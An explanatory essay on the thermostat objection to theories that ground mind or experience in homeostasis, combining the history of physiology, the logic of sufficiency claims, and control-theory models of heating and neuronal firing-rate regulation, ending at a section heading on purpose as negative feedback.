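# The Thermostat Objection to Homeostatic Criteria for Mind and Experience

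## What the thermostat objection says, and to whom

The thermostat objection is an argument in the philosophy of mind against theories that explain mind or experience by homeostasis, the regulation that keeps an organism's temperature, blood sugar and other internal conditions within the limits it needs to live. A household thermostat also regulates, by measuring a room's temperature and running the heating until the room returns to the set temperature. Almost nobody thinks a thermostat has thoughts or feelings, so regulation seems a poor explanation of either, unless living things regulate in some special way that the theorists have yet to specify.

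The comparison with a thermostat is very close for nerve cells. A neuron communicates by firing brief electrical pulses, and its average firing rate tends to return to an earlier level after a lasting disturbance. *Interplay between population firing stability and single neuron dynamics in hippocampal networks* reports an experiment in which researchers gave baclofen, a drug that quietens neurons, to networks of cells from the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. Firing dropped to about 1% of its starting rate, then recovered to 57% after a day and 103% after two days. The last figure is within the drift that untreated networks showed over the same time. Firing rose significantly when the researchers washed the drug out, so the drug had not worn off and the networks had compensated for it.

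Those figures are population averages. According to *The interplay between homeostatic synaptic scaling and homeostatic structural plasticity*, single neurons in living rodents also recover within days of a disturbance. But in *Subnetwork-Specific Homeostatic Plasticity in Mouse Visual Cortex In Vivo*, Barnes, Sammons and colleagues (2015) tracked individual cells in the visual cortex of adult mice after the removal of an eye. They found that only a fraction of the excitatory neurons regained their activity and that the inhibitory neurons showed no recovery.

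If someone opens a window in a heated room, the temperature falls, the thermostat switches the heating on, and the room warms up again. What does the neuron have that the thermostat lacks? Saying that the neuron is in a brain, and that brains have minds, does not answer the question. Blood vessels are in the brain too, and the theories at issue hold that regulation itself matters.

### The parts of a control loop

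Engineers and physiologists share a vocabulary for such systems. In negative feedback, a measured deviation causes a change that reduces the deviation. The regulated variable is the quantity the loop holds steady, such as room temperature or a neuron's average firing rate, and the set point is the value the loop returns it to. The error is the difference between the two at a given moment. An effector is a part that acts on the regulated variable, such as a house's heater or a neuron's ion channels, which are pores that let charged particles through the cell's membrane.

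Modell, Cliff and colleagues (2015), in *A physiologist's view of homeostasis*, add to these a sensor, an error detector that compares the sensor's signal with the set point, and a controller that turns the error into a command to the effectors. They call a quantity a "regulated variable" only if the system senses it. Blood pressure is a regulated variable because the body has sensors for it. The body has no sensors for heart rate, which it changes to regulate blood pressure.

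The scheme lends itself to mathematics. Bechtel and Bich (2024), in *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon*, reproduce an equation that the physiologist Harold Hammel proposed in 1965 for body temperature:

R − R₀ = α (Tₕ − Tₛₑₜ)

Tₕ is the measured temperature and Tₛₑₜ the set point, so the bracket is the error. R is the regulated metabolic rate and R₀ the basal rate, so the left-hand side is the body's response. For heat production, the constant α must be negative. When the body is colder than its set point, the bracket is also negative, so the response is positive and metabolism rises. The extra heat raises Tₕ, which reduces the error that triggered it.

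"Set point" is the most misleading of these terms. A thermostat has a part that holds its set point, and anyone can turn it. Physiologists looked for a corresponding part in animals and did not find it where they expected. According to Andrej Romanovsky, writing in 2018, the region of the hypothalamus that Hammel had likened to a thermostat does not compare the body's temperature with anything. Romanovsky prefers the term "balance point", meaning the temperature at which many independent loops together settle. Other physiologists keep "set point" as a metaphor for an animal that behaves as if it had a reference signal. *Mitochondrial Regulation of the Hippocampal Firing Rate Set Point and Seizure Susceptibility* describes neuroscientists' understanding of how firing-rate set points arise as still rudimentary. It is safest to use the term for the value to which a variable returns, whether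 or not any part of the system stores that value, and in this sense both a thermostat and a neuron have a set point.

### How homeostasis came to resemble a thermostat

Homeostasis did not begin as a theory of set points. Bechtel and Bich, both philosophers of biology, trace it to the French physiologist Claude Bernard, who in 1878 described the fluids that bathe the tissues as an internal environment. He thought birds and mammals lead a "free and independent life" because these fluids largely shield their tissues from the weather outside. Bernard did write of the "fixity" of the internal environment, but he called water relatively constant and oxygen "more or less constant", and he was concerned with whether the tissues could go on working.

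The American physiologist Walter Cannon coined the word "homeostasis" in 1926, choosing the Greek for "similar" over the Greek for "same" as its first half. His example was blood sugar, which ordinarily varies between 70 and 130 milligrams per decilitre. Serious symptoms appear only when it has fallen to about 45, and sugar spills into the kidneys only above 180. One of the processes that keep blood sugar in range does not need to compare a measurement with a target. When glucose is plentiful, some of it moves into the loose tissue under the skin and around the muscles, and it flows back when the level in the blood drops.

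Cannon also tested what regulation is good for, which he took to be coping with bad conditions. Bechtel's lecture slides, *Homeostasis and Cybernetics*, describe how Cannon removed animals' chains of sympathetic ganglia, clusters of nerve cells that help govern the heart, blood vessels and glands. The animals lived for long periods with few abnormalities. Under stress, however, they fainted in thin air and held their temperature and blood sugar much less well than intact animals.

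The narrowing came with cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines that the mathematician Norbert Wiener and others founded in the 1940s. Designers had used negative feedback since the water clocks of ancient Alexandria. The cyberneticists made it a general principle for biology and society, and Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow had already proposed it in 1943 as the mark of purposeful behaviour. According to Modell and colleagues, biomedical engineers applied control theory to the body in the 1960s, and Arthur Guyton's textbook taught students the approach. In 1982 Guyton wrote that essentially all of the body's control mechanisms work by negative feedback. The thermostat had become the standard illustration of homeostasis, so it was already familiar when philosophers needed a counterexample.

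Bechtel and Bich argue that physiology lost something when it narrowed homeostasis to a loop with a set point. A fever raises the temperature that an animal defends. Circadian clocks change the body's settings before the time of day when it needs them. Many loops act on the same variable, and each disturbs other variables that must also stay in bounds. Critics of the narrow picture coined a new term for nearly every such finding (heterostasis, rheostasis, allostasis). Bechtel and Bich would rather return to Bernard and Cannon, who focused on the organism and the conditions under which it can carry on the activities that keep it alive. That standard explains why a rise of one or two degrees during an infection counts as good regulation and a rise of four or five does not. A bare loop offers no such standard, because nothing in it determines whether its set point is good for the system.

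*Kinorhesis* credits the cyberneticists with moving physiology beyond a catalogue of stable conditions in mammals, and with prompting biologists to look for common mechanisms of control in invertebrates, plants and microbes. This was a real gain in generality, but the more general account also applied to thermostats.

The objection therefore has most force against the narrow idea, which a thermostat satisfies by construction. It has less force against the broad idea, since a thermostat does nothing to maintain the conditions of its own activity. But Bechtel and Bich, who are writing about physiology and make no claim about minds, would extend homeostasis to every organism, including bacteria. A theorist who rests mind on homeostasis in their sense avoids the thermostat objection but faces a similar one about bacteria. Movable set points and anticipation don't rule out ordinary machines either,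 since a programmable thermostat lowers its set point at night and can start the boiler before the household wakes.

### What a homeostatic criterion can claim

A homeostatic criterion is a claim that links regulation to mind or experience. The claim can be that regulation is necessary, so that nothing has a mind unless it regulates; that it is sufficient, so that whatever regulates has a mind; or that it is evidence, so that finding regulation in a system makes it more likely that the system has a mind.

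The thermostat is a counterexample only to the claim that homeostasis is sufficient for a mind. To refute the claim that it is necessary, one would need a mind that regulates nothing. Theorists of consciousness are sometimes careful to distinguish the two kinds of claim. Herzog, discussing models on which all conscious states are resonant states (patterns of brain activity that stabilise over a few hundred milliseconds), notes that Stephen Grossberg, who proposed one of the models, expressly did not claim that all resonant states are conscious. A resonating gadget without consciousness would not refute Grossberg, and a thermostat does not refute a theorist who says only that minds need homeostasis.

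With evidential claims the damage is a matter of degree, and a little probability theory shows how much. Let M be the hypothesis that a system has a mind, and R the observation that it regulates. The observation multiplies the odds on M by the ratio

P(R | M) / P(R | not M)

Suppose that everything with a mind regulates, so that the top of the ratio is 1. If one in a hundred mindless things regulates, then observing that a thing regulates multiplies the odds that it has a mind by a hundred. If half of all mindless things regulate, the observation only doubles the odds. Every thermostat, refrigerator and toilet cistern raises the bottom of the ratio and so weakens the evidence. Regulation would be no evidence at all only if mindless things regulated as often as things with minds, and they do not, because stones, for example, do not regulate. The ratio also depends on what else one knows. Regulation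 might be some evidence of mind in an unfamiliar object dredged from the sea floor, but it is very little evidence in a device built to hold a temperature, because the device's design already explains it.

Criteria also differ in whether they are meant to identify mind or experience. Mind here means having goals and beliefs, so the test is whether the system aims at anything and represents how things are. A system has experience if there is something it is like to be that system. A theorist can attribute either one without the other. The cyberneticists ascribed purposes to target-seeking torpedoes because of their behaviour, without suggesting that the torpedoes felt anything. Conversely, a theorist might grant a thermostat some dim experience but deny that it has any belief about the temperature. The thermostat is also a less convincing counterexample for goals than for experience. Hardly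 anyone says that it minds the cold, but people naturally say that it is trying to keep the house at twenty degrees, and it takes some argument to show that they do not mean it.

Three strengths and two targets make six possible criteria. The thermostat is a direct counterexample to two of them, the claim that regulation suffices for goals and beliefs and the claim that it suffices for experience. Whether the objection applies to a theorist therefore depends on what that theorist claims. The neuroscientists Antonio Damasio, Mark Solms and Anil Seth all tie experience to the regulation of the body, and IAI's *Consciousness begins with feeling, not thinking* names homeostatic feelings such as hunger and thirst as the source of consciousness. But in *Exploring the Concept of Homeostasis and Considering Its Implications for Economics*, Damasio and Damasio (2015) reject the thermostat analogy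 as too poor. They hold that basic homeostatic control runs automatically and without consciousness, and that feeling supplements it, so they do not claim that regulation is enough for experience.

### The premises

The full objection starts from the claim that meeting a homeostatic criterion is sufficient for having a mind. In the argument below, "mind" can mean either goals and beliefs or experience, as long as it means the same thing throughout.

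1. Any system that regulates a variable by negative feedback has a mind. (This is the criterion under attack.)
2. A thermostat regulates a variable by negative feedback.
3. So, if the criterion is true, a thermostat has a mind.
4. A thermostat has no mind.
5. So the criterion is false.
6. If its defenders reply that organisms meet some further condition which thermostats fail, then that condition does the real work, and regulation drops out of the explanation.

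The steps down to 5 are valid, so a defender who rejects 5 must deny premise 2 or premise 4. Premise 2 is hard to deny if homeostasis is understood narrowly. The objection works just as well with a computer that regulates its internal temperature by speeding up its fan when its processor runs hot, so it doesn't help to reply that homeostasis concerns a system's internal environment, whereas the thermostat regulates a room.

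Premise 4 rests on intuition, since no one has a test for experience that a thermostat could fail. Still, most people are surer of the premise than of any theory of consciousness, so it seems reasonable to reject a theory that conflicts with it. Arguments of the same form trouble many theories that have nothing to do with homeostasis. *Trivial Realisation Argument* (2015) maintains that many leading theories of consciousness imply, at least on the face of it, that simple artificial systems a computer scientist could easily build would be conscious. Herzog's "small network argument" makes a similar point against models of consciousness in neuroscience, using a very small network as the problem case. A defender of homeostasis may point out that other theories share the problem, but this does not repair the homeostatic criterion.

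Step 6 is too strong. Suppose that regulation is not sufficient for a mind, but that regulation together with some condition C is. It does not follow that C would be sufficient alone. A spark cannot start a fire without fuel, but that does not show that fuel would ignite without a spark. Whether regulation is unnecessary depends on whether a system that met C without regulating anything would still have a mind, and that has to be settled separately for each C. The objection does establish the weaker conclusion, still awkward for the theorist, that regulation is not the whole explanation and that anyone who appeals to a further condition must explain what it contributes.

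### The possible answers

A defender of the criterion can accept that the thermostat has a little of the property in question. The philosopher David Chalmers maintained in 1996 that a thermostat might be conscious. *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, from Chalmers's website, applies the same thought to Lloyd, who had tried to model conscious experience with a simple connectionist network, a web of idealised neurons. It argues that stopping at so simple a system would be faint-hearted. The position is consistent, and calling it absurd only repeats premise 4. *Consciousness as a Biological Phenomenon* disagrees, arguing that panpsychism, the view that mind or experience pervades nature, is implausible once it extends to non-living things. Acceptance also has a practical drawback. People want a theory of consciousness partly to judge hard cases, such as patients in a vegetative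 state, unfamiliar animals and machines. A criterion that every refrigerator meets doesn't help with these unless it comes with a way to tell how much experience a system has, and regulation by itself does not provide one.

A theorist can also give up the criterion by dropping the claim that regulation is sufficient for a mind, while still holding that minds need regulation or that regulation is some evidence of a mind. Both claims still have substance. If minds need regulation, for example, a system that regulates nothing has no mind, however well it talks. But the theorist can no longer hope to explain mind by regulation alone.

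The remaining option is to add a condition that the thermostat fails. Of the several proposed in the literature, three have enough support to be worth testing. The first is a self-produced set point. Processes inside an organism fix the values it defends, whereas a householder sets the thermostat. The second is precarious existence. A living thing's processes would stop if the network they belong to ceased to sustain them, while a thermostat that fails to warm the room is undamaged. The third is nested control, in which slower loops adjust the set points, parts or gains (the strength of response) of faster ones, whereas a simple thermostat has a single loop.

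Each condition must exclude the thermostat and also be relevant to mind or experience. It is easy to meet one of these requirements without the other. "Contains carbon compounds produced by living cells" excludes a thermostat made of metal and glass, but nobody has given a reason to think it bears on belief or feeling. "Responds to information about its surroundings" plainly bears on belief, but the thermostat meets this condition. Excluding the thermostat is also of little use if a slightly better device still qualifies. In the early days of cybernetics, W. Ross Ashby built the Homeostat, an electromagnetic machine that kept itself in a stable state when he disturbed it. If a condition excludes the thermostat but not the Homeostat, a critic can make the same argument using the Homeostat as the example.

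## How a thermostat holds a temperature and a neuron holds a firing rate

### Heating a room

A room warms up when its heater supplies heat faster than the walls and windows lose it. Write T for the temperature of the room, Tₒᵤₜ for the temperature outside and u for the heater's output in watts. The heat balance is then

C dT/dt = u − L (T − Tₒᵤₜ)

C is the energy it takes to warm the room by one degree, and L is the heat the room loses per second for each degree it is warmer than the air outside. Suppose C is 3 million joules per degree and L is 100 watts per degree. When it is 5°C outside, the room needs 1,500 watts to stay at 20°C. A heater that always ran at 1,500 watts would not control the temperature, and the room would cool to 10°C if the temperature outside fell to −5°C.

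An ordinary household thermostat can only turn the heater on or off. If it did both at exactly 20°C, the heater would switch on and off constantly, so designers leave a gap, called a dead band, between the two switching temperatures. Suppose a 3,000-watt heater turns on when the room falls to 19.5°C and stays on until the room reaches 20.5°C. When it is 5°C outside, the room takes about 33 minutes to warm across the band and about 33 minutes to cool back. When it is −5°C outside, the room warms more slowly and cools faster, so the heater runs for about 100 minutes and stays off for about 20. The thermostat has no outdoor sensor, but it still gives the room more heat on the colder day because the heater is on five sixths of the time instead of half.

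On-off control keeps the temperature near 20°C but never lets it settle. If the heater's output is adjustable, the simplest way to avoid this cycling is proportional control, which adds to a fixed output an amount proportional to the error. Hammel's equation for body temperature has this form. Suppose the heater gives 1,500 watts plus 500 watts for each degree below 20. The room then stays at exactly 20°C when it is 5°C outside. If the outside temperature drops to −5°C, the room settles at about 18.3°C, where the 1.7-degree error adds about 830 watts, just enough to replace the extra heat the room loses. It cannot stay any warmer than this, because a smaller error would add less heat. A stronger response, such as 1,000 watts per degree, would shrink this steady error but not remove it.

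### Integral control

Integral control does remove it. Instead of tying the heater's output to the present error, it ties the rate at which the output changes to the error:

du/dt = K (Tₛₑₜ − T)

K is a positive constant. The output rises while the room is too cold and falls while it is too warm. It stops changing only when the bracket is zero, which happens when T equals Tₛₑₜ. The outside temperature does not appear in that condition and affects only how much heat the room needs. By the heat balance, this is L (Tₛₑₜ − Tₒᵤₜ), or 1,500 watts on the milder day and 2,500 on the colder one. Nobody has to calculate these figures in advance, because the heater reaches them by accumulating error until the error is zero.

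This shows that the set temperature is the only possible resting place, but not that the room gets there. Let e stand for T − Tₛₑₜ. Differentiating the heat balance, with steady weather, and substituting the control law gives

C d²e/dt² + L de/dt + K e = 0

This is the equation of a damped spring. All three coefficients are positive, so the deviation shrinks to zero. If K is larger than L²/4C, the temperature overshoots and oscillates before settling, which is one reason engineers often combine integral control with proportional control.

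Two other properties of integral control matter for the comparison with neurons. First, it works only within the effector's capacity. At −15°C outside, the room would need 3,500 watts, so a 3,000-watt heater would run at full power and leave the room at 15°C. Second, the heater's output depends on accumulated past errors. If the weather suddenly turns mild after a cold week, the heater is still producing its cold-weather output, and the room overheats until the controller has accumulated enough error in the other direction.

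### The neuron's loop

A neuron needs an internal quantity that tracks how much it has been firing, and the leading candidate is calcium. Each electrical pulse opens channels that let calcium into the cell, and the cell then clears it more slowly. The calcium concentration therefore measures recent activity, and the cell can use it to regulate many other processes (Navarro, Salari and colleagues, 2020, *Sodium channels implement a molecular leaky integrator that detects action potentials*). According to *Dual separable feedback systems govern firing rate homeostasis* (Kulik, Jones and colleagues, 2019), a pervasive theory holds that neurons detect calcium and stabilise it by changing which ion channels they make.

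Suppose a neuron's input weakens and it fires less. Less calcium enters, and the calcium concentration inside the cell stays low for hours. Calcium-dependent signals then lead the cell to add receptors at its excitatory synapses (the junctions where other neurons stimulate it), or to change the numbers of sodium and potassium channels so that it fires more readily. Each unit of input now has a larger effect. The firing rate rises, calcium rises with it, and the signal for further change fades. If the neuron fires too much, the same steps run in the opposite direction.

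In this model the cell senses calcium, not firing itself. As Modell and colleagues use the term, the regulated variable would therefore be calcium, and the firing rate would stay steady because calcium rises and falls with it. A thermostat senses only the temperature at its own sensor, so a lamp beside it will leave the rest of the room cold. Anything that changed the amount of calcium entering the neuron per pulse would likewise make the loop settle at a different firing rate.

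A small example shows the recovery in numbers. Let r be the firing rate in pulses per second (hertz), I the input, and g the strength with which the neuron responds to input. The variable g stands for everything the cell can adjust, both receptors and channels. Let the set point be 4 Hz:

r = g I
dg/dt = K (4 − r)

At the start the input is 2 and g is 2, so the neuron fires at 4 Hz and g does not change. Now let the input fall to 1 and stay there. The rate drops at once to 2 Hz, the bracket becomes positive, and g begins to grow. Because the input is now 1, r and g are equal, and the solution is

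r(t) = 4 − 2 exp(−Kt)

With a time constant (1/K) of 24 hours, the rate recovers to 3.26 Hz after one day and 3.73 Hz after two. It approaches 4 Hz as g approaches 4, at which point the neuron's doubled response to its remaining input makes up for the half it lost.

The second line of the model is the heater's equation, du/dt = K (Tₛₑₜ − T), with different letters. The first line differs from the heat balance only in that g multiplies the input, whereas a heater adds warmth to a room. Miller and Cannon (2018) point out this difference in *Combined mechanisms of neural firing rate homeostasis*, where they represent the scaling of synapses by an equation of this form. Because g multiplies the input, no value of g can restore the rate if the input falls to zero, and g keeps growing until it reaches some physical limit.

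The loop is also slow. Miller and Cannon estimate that a neuron responds to a change of input in about 10 milliseconds, whereas changes in synaptic strength caused by its firing take at least tens of minutes, and probably several hours, to become measurable. This slowness is essential because a neuron carries information by varying its rate, and a fast loop would cancel the variation. Suppose the neuron in the example has recovered, with g at 4, and its input doubles for one minute. It fires at 8 Hz throughout that minute, and g falls by less than 0.1%. Over a long period, g stops drifting only if the errors above and below 4 Hz cancel out, so the loop holds the average rate steady.

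Body temperature is different, since a warm-blooded animal cannot tolerate large swings around a correct average. To illustrate what a neuron gains from regulating its average firing rate, Miller and Cannon simulated one whose input jumped between ten levels every half second. When the neuron was too excitable, it fired near its maximum whatever the input, and when it was not excitable enough, it hardly fired at all. In both cases its output carried almost no information about its input. They also simulated neurons under on-off (or "bang–bang") control and found that, with suitable settings, the mean and variance of the firing rate recovered after the input changed. A smooth recovery of the average therefore does not prove that a neuron uses integral control, just as a steady average room temperature does not prove that a heater does.

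### Evidence from recovering neurons

Turrigiano and colleagues (1998) supplied some of the first evidence for the loop in cultured cortical neurons. According to Miller and Cannon's summary of these early measurements, excitatory synapses grew stronger when experimenters artificially lowered the neurons' firing rates and weaker when they raised them. In the model, g changes in the same way. This shows that the effector moves in the right direction, but showing that the loop regulates the firing rate requires measuring the rate over time.

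Hengen, Torrado Pacheco and colleagues (2016) did this in living animals, recording individual neurons in the visual cortex of freely behaving rats as they slept and woke. To disturb the neurons, they sutured one eyelid shut, which, as *Linking Network Activity to Synaptic Plasticity during Sleep* explains, reduced activity in the visual cortex. According to *Associative properties of structural plasticity based on firing rate homeostasis*, the recordings ran continuously over several days. This matters because comparing different samples of cells on different days could show only that the average had recovered. Hengen and colleagues found that the neurons' firing rates gradually returned to a precise set point, which they describe as cell-autonomous, meaning it belongs to the individual cell.

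The recovery took place only while the rats were awake and active. Longer periods of waking produced more of it, and sleep suppressed it. This was a surprise, partly because a well-known hypothesis says that learning during the day raises firing rates and homeostasis during sleep lowers them again. But that hypothesis concerns neurons that fire too much, and the deprived neurons were firing too little. *Sleep promotes downward firing rate homeostasis* reports an experiment in which researchers first raised the firing rates in visual cortex. The neurons returned to their individual set points during sleep and not during waking, and their synapses weakened.

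These findings mean that K in the model is not constant. It is close to zero for upward corrections during sleep and for downward corrections during waking. The set point seems to persist throughout, since *Firing Rate Homeostasis in Visual Cortex of Freely Behaving Rodents* (Hengen, Lambo and colleagues, 2013) found firing-rate set points in both sleep and waking. A house would behave the same way if its thermostat stayed at 20°C while separate timers controlled when the heater and air conditioner could run.

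The baclofen experiment on hippocampal cultures tests another prediction of the model. In the worked example, g doubles to make up for the lost input, so if the input returns to 2, the neuron should fire at 8 Hz, twice its set point, until g comes down again. When the researchers washed out the baclofen after two days, firing rose to about three times its original rate, plus or minus about two thirds of that rate. A loop with a memory of past errors should produce this kind of rebound, as it did in the room that overheated after a cold week.

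In the same cultures, g corresponds to physical changes in the synapses and neurons. After two days of baclofen, the neurons' responses to single packets of neurotransmitter were a quarter larger than before and occurred almost five times as often. The neurons also needed less current to fire. The networks had recovered their firing rate, but their synapses no longer responded disproportionately to rapid bursts of pulses, as they had before treatment, so the networks had lost one way of distinguishing between patterns of input.

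Firing does not always recover. When the researchers used a different drug, CNQX, to block the receptors that carry most fast excitation, firing dropped to about 52% of its starting level and was at 40% two days later. Within four hours the cells' synapses had become more likely to release neurotransmitter, but this response did not restore the rate. One possible reason, given the multiplication in the model, is that adding receptors helps little if the drug blocks the new ones too. *Interplay between population firing stability and single neuron dynamics in hippocampal networks* raises another possibility, that blocking the receptors upsets the relation between firing and calcium, so that the cell no longer senses its activity correctly. The experiment does not decide between these explanations. It does show that neurons can recover from one disturbance and still fail to recover from a smaller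 one, since they recovered from baclofen, which had reduced firing much further.

### Two routes to the same rate

If neurons regulate only their activity, two disturbances with the same effect on activity should lead to the same correction. Kulik and colleagues tested this in fruit-fly larvae by eliminating the current through Shal, a potassium channel protein that helps end each electrical pulse. In some larvae, they removed Shal from a single type of motor neuron using RNA interference, which prevents a cell from making a given protein. In others, they changed one amino acid in the channel's pore, so the protein was present but carried no current.

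Suddenly blocking the current with a drug made normal neurons fire faster. But neurons that had developed without the current fired at normal rates, whether Kulik and colleagues had removed the channel protein or blocked its pore. The two groups had compensated differently. Neurons without the protein switched on a gene called Krüppel, which led to a larger calcium-activated potassium current, and they also increased a second potassium current. Neurons with the blocked pore increased only the second current, and none of the channel genes measured became more active.

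They propose that the neuron has two feedback systems, one with a sensor for the amount of Shal protein and one with a sensor for activity. They cite earlier work in which Krüppel did not respond to mutations in eight other genes, each of which alters neural activity. If Krüppel responded to activity, at least some of those mutations should have switched it on. The two routes also had different effects on behaviour. All the adult flies with the blocked pore climbed 10 centimetres up a glass tube within 10 seconds, as normal flies do, but none of the flies that lacked the protein in all their neurons did so within 30 seconds. A normal firing rate in one kind of neuron evidently does not guarantee that the rest of the nervous system works.

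Another experiment by Kulik and colleagues helps distinguish a set point from a mere resting level. When they removed both Shal and Krüppel, the neurons fired more slowly than normal. The neurons could have been defending a new, lower rate, or they could have stopped defending any rate. The researchers reasoned that neurons with a new set point would reach it as accurately as normal neurons reach theirs. Instead, the rates varied more from cell to cell, which suggests that control had broken down. Similarly, if ten similar flats are all at 17°C, their thermostats are probably set to 17°C, but if the flats range from 12°C to 19°C, the heating has probably failed.

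The experiment is less direct than Hengen's in two ways. Kulik and colleagues inferred compensation from the contrast between a sudden loss of current and a lasting one, without watching any neuron recover, and they acknowledge that they have no direct information about the immediate effects of their two genetic changes. They also measured firing rates in response to half-second pulses of injected current, which reflect excitability rather than the average rate in a behaving animal. The fly results fit both views of excitability that Yang and Prescott (2023) describe in *Homeostatic regulation of neuronal function*. The cell may regulate excitability by adjusting its channels, or it may adjust excitability to regulate its firing rate.

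### A sodium channel as a thermostat

Navarro and colleagues explicitly compare a neuron's control of its firing rate to household heating. They studied serotonin-releasing neurons in the brainstem of rats, which fire steadily at about 3 to 5 Hz without any stimulation. A neuron's sodium channels open to produce each pulse and then shut down. Most are ready again within milliseconds, but about a fifth enter a different state and take hundreds of milliseconds or longer to recover. If the next pulse comes before they have recovered, more channels join them, so the fraction of unavailable channels rises with the firing rate. It settled at about 0.3 when the researchers stimulated a cell five times a second and at about 0.5 at twenty times a second.

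With fewer channels available, the neuron fires more slowly, which completes the feedback loop. To test this, Navarro and colleagues blocked the neurons' own sodium channels with a toxin and used a computer to inject the current that simulated channels would have supplied. This let them switch the slow state on and off in the same living cell. The 13 neurons they tested fired more slowly with the slow state on, and the difference was greater when they drove the cells harder. The cells could still fire rapidly for a short time.

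In their analogy, the neuron is the furnace, its firing rate is the temperature indoors, and changing input is the weather. They call the similarity "quite striking", but say that in the neuron, unlike in a thermostat, the sensor, the set point and the controller are all the same thing, which is the way the channel moves between its states.

The mathematics suggests a less close analogy. Navarro and colleagues describe the channels as a leaky integrator, which accumulates a signal and loses what it has accumulated at the same time:

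dy/dt = x − y/τ

In this equation, x is the incoming signal, y the accumulated amount and τ the time constant of the leak. If x holds steady, y settles at τx, so it is proportional to the signal and disappears if the signal does. Over periods longer than τ, which is under a second in their recordings at the cell's resting voltage, the loop behaves like the proportional heater that left the room at 18.3°C. It reduces the effect of a change in input without cancelling it. The neurons with the slow state still fired faster when they received more current. The loop therefore doesn't return the neuron to the same rate whatever the input, and "set point" fits it only loosely. It does provide negative feedback on firing, but it is not what returned the rats' visual neurons to their earlier rates over days.

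### Whether the set point belongs to the cell or the network

Hengen and colleagues found that individual neurons return to their own firing rates. In the baclofen experiment, by contrast, the cultures recovered their average rate and the spread of rates across neurons, but most individual neurons settled at different rates than before.

The researchers recorded from 314 neurons in five treated networks and counted a neuron as recovered if its rate after two days did not differ significantly from its rate before the drug. Only 11% passed. The test evidently fails neurons for even modest drift, since only 23% of 490 neurons in untreated networks passed it, although a neuron's starting rate was a good guide to its rate two days later (the rank correlation was 0.8). When the researchers followed 192 neurons by imaging calcium instead of recording pulses, 46% had returned to their earlier levels.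 With both methods, the average rate recovered while many individual neurons did not, but the proportion of unrecovered neurons differed considerably.

*Interplay between population firing stability and single neuron dynamics in hippocampal networks* takes this as evidence for rules of regulation that operate across the whole network. In the model, that would mean replacing r in the control law with the network's mean rate:

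dgᵢ/dt = K (4 − mean of r)

Each neuron i adjusts its own gᵢ in response to an error in the network's mean firing rate. Two neurons that began at 3 and 5 Hz could end at 6 and 2 Hz, and the loop would make no correction, because the mean would still be 4 Hz.

The evidence does not require such a rule, because a steady average can also come from many imprecise neurons. Suppose each of 314 neurons has its own set point and returns to it with a typical error of 50%, in a random direction. If the neurons have similar starting rates, most of the errors cancel, and the mean is off by only about 50/√314, or just under 3%. A recording would then show a stable average across unstable cells, even though nothing in the network sensed that average. Showing that the network has its own set point would take further evidence, for instance that some neurons fire more to make up for others that cannot recover.

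The evidence that each cell has its own set point is also incomplete. Kulik and colleagues eliminated the Shal current in only one type of motor neuron and found that the altered cells compensated. They argue that changing so few neurons would hardly have affected the larva's behaviour, so the cells must have detected the problem themselves. This is a good argument that a single neuron can compensate, but by their own account the neuron may have detected a missing protein rather than a wrong firing rate. The rat experiments provide better evidence about firing rates, but even in visual cortex the results are mixed, since the mice that Barnes and colleagues studied recovered only partially.

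The answer may depend on what the neurons do. Many cells in the hippocampus fire when the animal is in a particular place, and they change as it learns. In one experiment on freely moving mice, only a quarter of these place cells had the same properties five days later, while the population as a whole represented space as well as before. Summarising earlier work, *Optogenetic stimulation of memory-tagged neurons elicits endogenous patterns of neural activity* (2025) similarly describes hippocampal population activity as homeostatic over minutes, across different environments and behaviours, including sleep, while individual neurons change to encode events and locations. A hippocampal neuron that always returned to its old rate would be poorly suited to this encoding, but a stable individual rate may be more useful in the visual cortex.

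Whether individual neurons or only networks have set points determines what corresponds to the thermostat. If each neuron has a set point, a brain contains billions of thermostat-like devices. If only networks have them, the thermostat's counterpart is a population of cells, and a single neuron is more like one radiator in a large building. In either case, the regulator can work in a dish, outside any animal, which matters for the question of experience.

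### The same law in different materials

In the shared equation, a correction accumulates for as long as there is an error. Yang and Prescott say this happens in ordinary home heating as well as in neurons, because a room's temperature reflects all the heat the furnace has supplied minus all the heat that has escaped. But in that description the accumulation happens in the room, which leaks heat. Engineers call control integral when the controller accumulates the error, which an on-off thermostat does not do. Strictly, then, the model neuron has the same control law as a heater with an integral controller, but shares only negative feedback with an ordinary wall thermostat. This does not weaken the objection, because engineers can build an integral controller for a heater.

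The physical differences begin with the comparator, or error detector. An electronic thermostat has a circuit for this. Kulik and colleagues observe that nobody has yet identified the molecular basis of a homeostatic set point in any system. The cell may not need a separate part. Suppose that it adds receptors at a constant rate a and that calcium causes it to remove them at a rate b r, in proportion to its firing. Then

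dg/dt = a − b r = b (a/b − r)

This is integral control with a set point of a/b. If a is four times b, the neuron returns to 4 Hz because two opposing processes balance only at that rate. Nothing in the neuron stores the number 4 or performs a subtraction. Explaining where the set point comes from requires explaining what fixes a and b. An old mechanical thermostat also lacks a comparator. Its strip of two metals bends as it cools until it closes an electrical contact, so the same part measures the temperature and responds to the error.

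A neuron also has to keep replacing its effectors. The heater on the wall will be the same heater next month, but a neuron's channels and receptors wear out, and Yang and Prescott describe the number in the membrane as the outcome of continual insertion and continual turnover. This affects the control law. If the cell loses channels faster when it has more of them, its accumulated correction leaks away. Add to the worked example a term that pulls g back towards its original value of 2:

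dg/dt = K (4 − r) − D (g − 2)

If D is as large as K, the rate recovers from 2 Hz to only 3 Hz. If D is a tenth of K, it reaches about 3.8 Hz. Exact recovery therefore requires the cell to keep its correction while replacing the molecules that maintain it. The final average of the baclofen cultures had a margin of error of 14 percentage points, so their recovery may have been exact or may have fallen slightly short because of a small leak.

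A neuron has many effectors, whereas a simple heating system has one. Yang and Prescott give the example of three types of channel that produce the same excitability in proportions of 20:20:60, 0:20:80 or 50:50:0. If one type fails, the cell can compensate with the others, as the fly neurons did without Shal. But each type of channel usually affects several properties of the cell, so a change that corrects the firing rate may disturb another property the cell must regulate, such as its volume or energy use. A heater also has side effects, such as drying the air, but the thermostat does not have to regulate them.

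Finally, a neuron probably has several sensors, whereas a simple thermostat has one. Calcium tracks the neuron's activity, the slow state of the sodium channels tracks it over a much shorter period, and some enzymes that calcium activates switch off slowly enough that their state also reflects past activity. The fly experiments suggest a different kind of sensor, which responds to the amount of a particular protein whether or not the neuron is firing normally. If so, a single neuron has at least two set points, one for its activity and one for the amount of that protein.

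## Whether regulation alone is enough for goals or beliefs

A model neuron and a heater with an integral controller follow the same control law. If following such a law is enough to have a goal, then both have goals, whatever their other differences.

### Purpose as negative feedback

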